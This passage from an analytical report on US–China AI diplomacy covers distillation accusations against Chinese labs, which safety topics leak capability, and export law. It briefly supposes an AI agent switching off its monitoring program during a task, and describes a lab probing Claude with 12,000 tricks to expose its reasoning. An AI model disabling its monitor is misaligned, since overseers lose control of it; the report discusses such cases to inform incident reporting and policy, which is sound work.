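Trade diplomacy explains who talked and when. Bessent, the treasury secretary, pushed for the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and the first AI session took place during a round of trade talks. The series of Trump–Xi summits also gave officials regular deadlines and a reason to produce something to announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Michelle Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, which can show results and build trust. He was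 contrasting farm trade with the harder subjects of AI and chips, but a hotline is probably the easiest part of AI to agree on.

So trade diplomacy probably gave the two countries the opportunity to talk, and cyber incidents gave them the subject. Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier was probably a background reason to take China seriously. Rivalry may also explain why the agreements stayed modest. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

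The talks are fragile because they depend on trade. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but according to AsiaOne, its future appears to depend on another meeting between them in Miami in mid-December. The Shenzhen summit went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier, on 16 November. A collapse of the truce would be a harder test. If officials kept the AI channel open after that, it would be good evidence that both governments value the channel for its own sake.

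## Whether engagement gives away a strategic advantage

The best-documented way for Chinese labs to acquire American AI capability is distillation, which they can do through ordinary customer accounts without attending a safety meeting. The critics' claim that safety exchanges leak capability therefore depends mainly on how much a rival could learn from discussing each safety topic.

### The accusations of 2026

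Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) explains how the company traced fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic compared IP addresses and the technical data attached to each request. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

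The US government made similar charges in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the State Department sent a cable on 24 April telling its diplomats worldwide to raise the subject with other governments. The department conceded in the cable that distilled models match the originals only on some benchmarks and don't "replicate the full performance of the original system".

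On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, released a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop).

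Anthropic released its own figures the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven Chinese labs and counted the exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
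| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ in length, so daily averages are a better comparison than totals. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February would take about four hours. But the shorter periods may have been unusually busy. SenseTime instead bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the answers.

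China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Its commerce ministry called them "legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). The law is less clear than the word "steal" suggests. Fortune (2026) noted in June that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, although using stolen credit cards to open accounts is a crime almost anywhere.

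Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these accusations. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and an expert on stock-market listings told Fortune that the affair might help Anthropic's own share sale by making the company look strategically important. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no direct evidence that the government directed them. Still, the accusations are specific and come from several American companies as well as the US government, so the labs probably did distil American models on a large scale, though it's much less certain how much they gained.

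### How much distillation explains

In February, Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, a weaker claim than the agencies'. EconoTimes notes that none of the disclosures measures distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

Some of the dates fit poorly with the stronger claim. The agencies believe that DeepSeek's campaign fed its V3 and R1 models, but several of the American models they list as targets came out after R1, including GPT-5, which appeared more than six months later. Those models might have contributed to later updates of V3 and R1, but not to the release that caused a shock in January 2025. The agencies also believe that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was at most 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3, so it can have influenced only the last few weeks of K3's training,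 though older Claude models had much more time to contribute.

Analysts who credit efficiency point to attention, the mechanism a model uses to work out how each token in a text relates to the others. In the basic version, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling a text from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from about 100 million to about 400 million. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found algorithms that make these calculations about ten times simpler by concentrating on the most relevant tokens. He thinks they did this because they were short of chips. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, estimates that some Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models.

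The two explanations are compatible because they mostly explain different things. More efficient attention lets a lab process long documents with less compute and so do more with its chips, while distillation gives it good examples of reasoning to learn from. Burke's explanation is therefore a good reason to think that Chinese labs would remain serious competitors, though perhaps from further behind, if American companies blocked every fraudulent account.

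Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. After a 90% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic found for all three labs in February. After a 99% cut, it would yield about 1.5 million. Even that might be useful, since Anthropic found in its own experiments that a lab can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected.

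If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind over the next year. But the United States also tightened its chip restrictions in November, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

### Ordinary accounts and safety meetings

Distillation doesn't depend on safety dialogues, though critics of engagement sometimes cite it as a reason not to talk to Chinese labs about safety. A lab buys access from a proxy service that runs thousands of accounts under false names, then sends its requests through those accounts and trains on the answers.

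The pattern of attacks supports this. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. Zhipu tried to extract the hacking ability of Fable, which was publicly available, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those were less protected. Access and safeguards explain both outcomes. The White House's plans, as Security Management describes them, also focus on products, and include telling American companies about distillation attempts and helping them coordinate their defences.

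Distillation does provide evidence on two of the critics' concerns. It shows that some Chinese labs will deceive an American company to gain capability, so their staff might well try to learn more from a safety meeting than the hosts intended. It also shows that the American lead is fragile, because a company can't sell its best public model without letting customers see what the model produces. That may be a reason to value each month of the lead more. But the evidence doesn't show whether a safety exchange would give away months of the lead or only hours.

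Experts should probably avoid discussing how companies detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic describes a lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for exposing the model's reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. A detailed conversation about Anthropic's detection methods could have spared that lab much of this trial and error. Knight and Singer would let American and Chinese experts discuss filters that sit outside a model. That seems reasonable for filters that block questions about nerve agents but not for filters that catch distillers, and companies may run both on the same systems.

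The response to distillation could also make honest exchanges harder. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, while keeping safety researchers and outside evaluators informed. An evaluator in Shanghai who sends Claude thousands of similar questions from a new account looks much like a distiller. If Anthropic secretly weakened the answers, the evaluator might publish a comparison that made Claude look less dangerous than it is. An agreed way for foreign testers to identify themselves would prevent this, although a distiller might pose as a tester.

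### What the accusations mean for promises

Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, SenseTime and Zhipu, five of the seven labs that Anthropic accuses, had signed the AIIA Commitments. Breaking an American company's terms of service doesn't violate that pledge. A company that cheats a competitor may still sincerely want its models not to help terrorists, because it would share the consequences of a disaster, while distillation mostly hurts the competitor.

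Some labs' treatment of their own customers is more worrying. Anthropic found that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who reached its models through outside coding tools. The forwarded requests included company documents and working passwords for a Russian government database. DeepSeek had promised in the AIIA pledge to stop its models from revealing private information and business secrets, but if Anthropic's account is right, it was sending such information to an American competitor.

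Foreign partners depend on what a lab tells them, much as its customers do. They therefore have good reason to give little credit for promises that nobody can check, and more for those that outsiders can test on released weights. Promises are still worth asking for, because breaking one in a way outsiders can detect at least damages the lab's reputation.

Secret forwarding can also distort safety tests. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a Chinese model through the developer's website, and the developer forwards 300 of them to Claude. If Claude refuses all 300 and the Chinese model refuses half of the rest, the evaluator measures a refusal rate of 65% for a model whose real rate is 50%. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's August model through the company's online interface. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that DeepSeek forwarded those tests, but evaluators can rule out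 forwarding by running the model's weights themselves.

### Which safety topics carry capability

The leak that engagement's critics fear most depends on the subject under discussion. Bucknall and colleagues sorted four areas of technical safety work into an easier pair, verification methods and protocols, and a harder pair, infrastructure and evaluations. They were weighing several dangers at once. Their reasons suggest a finer order for anyone concerned only with how much capability a rival would gain:

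| Topic | What a rival could gain | Capability carried |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, safety frameworks and reviews of published research | Mostly what both sides already know | Very little |
| Ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data centres, and occasionally a new fact about a model | Little |
| Software for running tests | Tools that may also speed up ordinary development | Little |
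| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Ways to get better performance, and a score to aim for | Moderate |
| New training methods that make models safer | Better models | Potentially a lot |
| A shared computing centre for safety research | The use of scarce chips | Potentially a lot |

The last two rows differ most from Bucknall and colleagues' grouping. They don't include training methods among their four areas, though they cite learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that also improves performance. They put testing software and shared computing centres together under infrastructure, but the two are very different for a Chinese lab, because anyone can download Inspect, the British testing program, while Chinese developers are short of chips. A shared centre would let each side watch what the other was doing, which Bucknall and colleagues think would make it harder to gain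 a large advantage unnoticed. That offers some protection, but a lab could still train a better model while the other side watched.

Cooperating on a safety topic can be risky even if it does little to advance a rival's capabilities. Inspectors who check the chips in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. A dishonest partner could also build a hidden flaw into a shared verification tool and later exploit that flaw to fake compliance with a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over one another's territory using sensors with an agreed resolution. A similar rule could let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing anything else.

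### Human feedback and incident reports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example of a safety technique that carries a lot of capability. It works in three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. A second model learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The first model practises on new requests and adjusts itself to produce answers with higher scores.

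If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the second model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The training procedure is the same whether people reward an answer for refusing to help build a bomb or for containing clear code. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. If one country had kept the method secret, explaining it to a rival for safety reasons would have given away a major advance.

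Explaining the method today would give away almost nothing, because developers everywhere already use versions of it. The expensive part is the feedback, and a Chinese lab has allegedly obtained some of that without any help from safety researchers. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, so that Claude did the scoring in the second step. How much a discussion gives away depends on both the topic and what the other side already has. Safety researchers should be most careful with training methods that are new and unpublished.

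By contrast, incident reporting would give away little. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and who should receive which information. Suppose an American company discovers that an AI agent switched off the program monitoring it while fixing a customer's software. A useful report would give the date, the type of task, what the agent did, how long it ran unmonitored and how the company stopped it. A Chinese lab could then check its own agents for the same behaviour. It wouldn't learn how to build a better agent, because the report needn't include the training data, the weights or even the exact instructions.

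There are exceptions. If an AI agent broke into a widely used program through an unknown flaw, a detailed report would show others how to exploit the flaw until it was fixed. A report about an unreleased model would also reveal one of its capabilities. Both sides could withhold the technical details until a fix was available and leave out the model's name. The report would still be a useful warning.

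### What each kind of engagement could leak

Public commitments are the safest of the five kinds of engagement because they concern safety frameworks, which foreign labs can read once published, whether or not they have signed anything. Official talks are nearly as safe when they concern incident reports or military decisions, but they would transfer much more capability if governments added joint research on new training methods.

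Most meetings of scientists belong near the top of the table too, because scientists mainly discuss published work and what to do about it. The risk is that a researcher who has just found a way to make a model reason better will mention it over dinner, which no agenda can prevent. Companies can reduce this risk by sending policy or testing staff instead of the people who train the newest models.

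Exchanges of testing methods carry an intermediate risk, and it makes sense to judge them by what is shared. Two institutes that compare grading procedures but withhold their hazardous questions and prompting techniques give away far less than two that swap complete tests.

Technical and commercial help varies most in how much advantage it gives away. If an American cloud company hosted Kimi in return for published safety tests, Moonshot would get revenue, which it could spend on computing power, but it wouldn't learn how American models work. Legal access to Claude would be a much worse inducement. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and offering it in return for safer conduct would give the labs by contract what they have allegedly been taking through false accounts. The evidence on distillation counts most directly against engagement here, because a deal could limit the number of requests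 and forbid training on the answers, but the labs are accused of breaking exactly such rules.

### Has a safety exchange strengthened a Chinese lab?

The critics' case would be far stronger if they had a documented example of a safety exchange that made a Chinese lab's models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with techniques that could leak, such as better prompts, rather than with an actual leak from an exchange.

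Two cases come fairly close to engagement giving away an advantage. Britain's Inspect software did strengthen the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it did so by improving the laboratory's ability to test models. The second case is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues write that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese developer 01.AI, and that a team at the Microsoft laboratory introduced residual networks, a major advance in machine learning, in 2015. A foreign institution can clearly strengthen another country's AI industry by training people there. But Microsoft Research Asia was a commercial laboratory that employed researchers for years, and American developers benefited from its work too.

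Even if no safety exchange on the public record has strengthened a Chinese lab, that would be only weak evidence that none ever did. A lab that picked up a useful idea at a workshop would have no reason to announce it, and the person who let it slip might never find out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that past exchanges have leaked something valuable, and that any such leak would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. If there is no public case, the chance of a leak falls only to

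$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.26$$

or about 26%. If leaks had an 80% chance of becoming public, the same silence would lower it to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the second is closer to the situation with distillation, where the American company keeps a record of every request. Nobody keeps such a record of a conversation.

There is no public case of safety engagement giving away a strategic advantage, and the amount of contact makes that slightly more reassuring. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. If this work regularly gave Chinese labs large advantages, someone would probably have noticed by now. But most of those papers were public, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in private exchanges about unreleased models.

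The ranking of topics is therefore more useful than the lack of a known case. It also implies that the potential loss from talks is smaller than the loss from distillation, because two days of talks about incident reports can't plausibly transfer as much as 151 million exchanges with Claude.

### What the law allows

Existing law blocks many of the riskier exchanges and occasionally hinders safe ones. The clearest example is the US Entity List, which includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Americans generally need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. Those rules generally don't cover information that is already public.

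An American researcher could probably discuss a published paper on deceptive models with the academy's staff. Sending them an unpublished testing program, or explaining in detail how it works, might require a licence. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics following national guidance may need to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult a government list of controlled items, such as encryption software. They think few of these procedures cover how AI research in particular might help a rival. A short official statement on which safety topics need no licence would remove much of the doubt.

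The American chip restrictions of 16 November 2026 make little difference to most engagement, because meetings and pledges don't require advanced chips. They do make it harder to offer chips as an inducement or build a shared computing centre, two of the options that would transfer the most capability. The declaration the United States signed with nine allies the same month may also make people in those countries warier of technical help.

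According to a Fudan University analysis of the distillation dispute, future American export controls and sanctions are likely to target models and algorithms more directly. If the US government defined those terms broadly, a rule meant to stop the transfer of training methods might also cover the software that evaluators use.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

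Foreign testers could therefore keep downloading Chinese weights and querying Chinese models online. A lab might have to involve the ministry before sending unreleased weights or an unpublished method to a British institute. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 while Moonshot was hosting it, before the company released the weights, and that kind of test would probably remain possible. But testers who can only use a hosted model can't retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, so the Chinese rules may hinder the test that matters most for an open-weight release.
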